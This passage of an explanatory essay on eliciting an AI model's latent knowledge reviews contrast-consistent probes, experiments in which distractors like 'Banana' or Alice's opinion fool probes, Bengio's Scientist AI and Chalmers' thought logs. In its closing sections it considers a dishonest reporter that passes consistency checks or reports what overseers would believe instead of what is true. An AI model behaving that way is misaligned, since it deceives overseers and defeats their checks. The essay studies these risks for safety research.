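Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7 per cent of the time. Burns and colleagues also put absurd answers before the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggests that a model's internal states can remain informative when its answers get worse. The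 result is weaker evidence about falsehood in particular, because they found that putting correct answers before the questions had a similar effect.

### Which side is true?

The loss does not determine which of the probe's outputs means "true", just as the rules of algebra do not determine which square root of −1 is called i. Replacing p with 1 − p reverses all the probe's verdicts. If p is perfectly consistent, so that p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) = 1, this only swaps the values of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), and neither term of the loss changes.

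An inconsistent probe can break the tie, but for an irrelevant reason.

| Probe | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Consistent, reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Inconsistent, reversed | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The last probe has a lower loss than the one above it only because the second term rewards numbers near 0 but not numbers near 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) later corrected this asymmetry, restoring the tie for inconsistent probes too.

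In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored the probe in whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the answers. They also suggest a way to fix the direction without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should give a falsehood. The side on which the probe puts the joint statement is then the false side. This relies on outside knowledge of what "and" means, because every such check would give the same result if we swapped "true" with "false" and the meaning of "and" with that of "or". But people know what "and" means in English, and a single question with a known answer would also fix the direction. Fixing the direction is therefore a minor problem, provided that the probe has found truth at all.

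### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking many things other than truth or its reversal. The questions can be divided into two groups in any way, with h equal to 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. With twenty questions, there are more than a million ways to choose h.

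As Farquhar and colleagues note, this does not show that a simple probe can express every division, or that training would find it. But requiring the probe to be simple may rule out few divisions. Burns and colleagues used linear probes, which multiply each number in the model's state by a weight, add up the results and squash the total into the range from 0 to 1. If the state has 10,000 numbers, the probe has 10,000 weights to adjust, and 600 questions impose only 1,200 conditions on them. Such a probe could usually fit almost any even division of those questions. The division it learns then depends on what is prominent in the model's activity.

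Farquhar and colleagues showed this with film reviews. They ended half of the prompts with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed", chosen at random. In the model Chinchilla, probes that had distinguished positive from negative reviews now did no better than chance, and many instead detected perfectly which word ended the prompt. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and reported her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes then mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

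In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always giving the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but it never stated her view of the text. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting points, predicted her wrong answers about companies but answered well about other topics. Two other methods without labels were less affected. The results also varied between models, and one that had been further trained to follow instructions was more resistant. The researchers had to repeat Alice's explicit opinion several times to get a similar effect in that model. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout.

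Even "Alice's opinion" is only one interpretation of what the probes found. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the film reviews, the probe may have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, since that rule predicts the same outputs.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the failure by noting that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is their wording. The next most prominent difference may not be truth. Further tests of logical consistency might remove distractions like bananas, but they are less likely to exclude a coherent person's opinions, which satisfy the same logical rules as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps the models predict what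 those people and groups write.

### Treating statements as evidence

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed from the start to distinguish truth from opinion. It has a world model, which generates causal theories to explain its data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. If the data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system records only that someone wrote it. The truth of the sentence is a latent (unobserved) variable that, like the writer's aims and mistakes, may have helped cause the writing.

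How strongly a statement supports its own truth depends on why people made it. Suppose people are four times as likely to call a bridge safe when it is safe as when it isn't. Ten independent statements multiply the odds that it is safe by 4¹⁰, or about a million, but ten repetitions of one engineer's report multiply them only by 4.

The system weights theories by how well they predict the data and by a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's, which falls exponentially with a theory's length in bits. The prior is meant to prevent needlessly elaborate theories without limiting their length. Bengio and colleagues also expect short causal theories to be easier for people to understand, as scientific theories often are. Limits on computing add a preference for theories that make inference require less computation, so on their account the system would use chemistry for large molecules even though quantum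 physics is more general. These preferences would favor the middle-level concepts that are so hard to define in Lewis's canonical language.

A prior that favours shorter theories does not by itself favour truth over opinion. A theory that describes only what people believe about a bridge is shorter than one that also describes the bridge's condition. The longer theory is preferred only if it predicts something more, such as the readings of a strain gauge or that strangers independently agree.

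Where there is no such evidence, as with the invisible theft, simplicity does help. The laws that explain visible thefts imply that a diamond leaves the room when a thief carries it out. A theory on which this happens only if somebody could find out needs an extra clause, as quaddition does. The prior therefore favours theories that include the theft. But someone still has to identify which of the world model's variables means that the diamond is in the room. Under the proposal, the world model states its theories in ordinary or formal language, but a network might produce the sentence "The diamond is in the room" whenever people would believe it. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their design has to meet this challenge.

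Bengio and colleagues also propose that the system keep every plausible interpretation of an instruction and reject any action that is dangerous under a sufficiently plausible one. Suppose "keep the diamond safe" could require that the diamond be safe or only that it look safe, and the system gives each reading equal weight. A plan that only makes the diamond look safe then has a 50 per cent chance of violating the instruction, so the system rejects it. But if the intended reading takes 20 more bits to express, its weight is about one in a million, and the plan may pass. Changing the language used to express the readings can easily change the difference in their lengths by that much. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question but do not settle it.

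The proposal was a research plan. When it appeared, researchers had tried the relevant training methods only on theories about narrow domains with short descriptions, and Bengio and colleagues wrote that no one had yet shown how to scale the methods up.

### Logging a system's thoughts

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) connects research on trained models directly to Lewis's work. Lewis (1974) asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody can collect all those facts about a person, but researchers can inspect every connection in a network and rerun it under different conditions. Chalmers proposes that they try to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and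 "humans" are both active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The log must also distinguish believing that a war has begun from wanting one to begin.

Chalmers finds two main principles in theories of what internal states represent. One is information (what a state correlates with) and the other is use (what the state causes the system to do). Probes rely mainly on information, but researchers can combine them with tests of use. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found activity that corresponded to the colour of the piece on each square. When they changed the activity for one square from black to white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there, so the activity affected play as well as correlating with the colour.

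Such interventions can also reveal that a representation is narrower than it seems. Researchers altered another network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concluded in 2025 that there was not yet a broad and reliable technique for logging thoughts. Training a probe requires known answers, which are easy to get for a board game but much harder for most of the world.

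Testing how a predictor uses its internal states could in principle separate truth from opinion. Suppose the vault has scales under the diamond. Changing the state that represents the diamond's location should change the predictor's forecast of the weight on the scales. Changing the state that represents what the guard believes should change its forecast of what the guard will say, but not its forecast of the weight. Othello cannot provide this test because it involves no opinion about the board that could differ from the actual position.

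Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, combine such tests with a preference for simplicity. They divide a network into parts and explain each one. An explanation must be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what its part does, within a chosen tolerance. Checking this on data from interventions makes the explanation faithful to causes as well as correlations. They prefer the most concise explanation that passes. They set a threshold for fit instead of trading fit against simplicity because they already have a complete description of the network, unlike scientists working with noisy data.

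They acknowledge that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. Conciseness in this sense does little to separate truth from opinion, since "what is true" and "what people think is true" differ by only two words in English.

### What simplicity adds

Labels can fix the direction of a probe and exclude any reading that gets known answers wrong. Consistency checks exclude states that treat a sentence and its negation alike, and interventions exclude states that the model doesn't use. All these tests still leave readings that agree with truth wherever anyone has checked and differ elsewhere, such as "true if people can check it, and otherwise false". Only some preference for simpler or more natural readings excludes these. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter could always learn to pass consistency checks, because there are many consistent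 stories and people also rely on simplicity to choose among them.

Whether simplicity favours truth or human opinion can depend on the size of the predictor, the language of description, and whether the penalty is on length or computing time. Cases in which researchers know the labellers are wrong would provide better evidence. For example, engineers could show the labellers pictures from one camera and keep those from a second camera for the test. A reporter that simulates the labellers would fail when the second camera shows a theft that the first one missed.

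A reporter that simulates someone who has seen the footage from both cameras would pass the test, so the engineers would need a third camera to catch it. With each new source of evidence, the simulated person is better informed and their opinion is closer to the truth. The two still differ in cases where no person could find out what happened. For those cases, the engineers can only assume that a reporter that has told the truth in every case they could check will keep doing so, which is itself a preference for the simpler reading.
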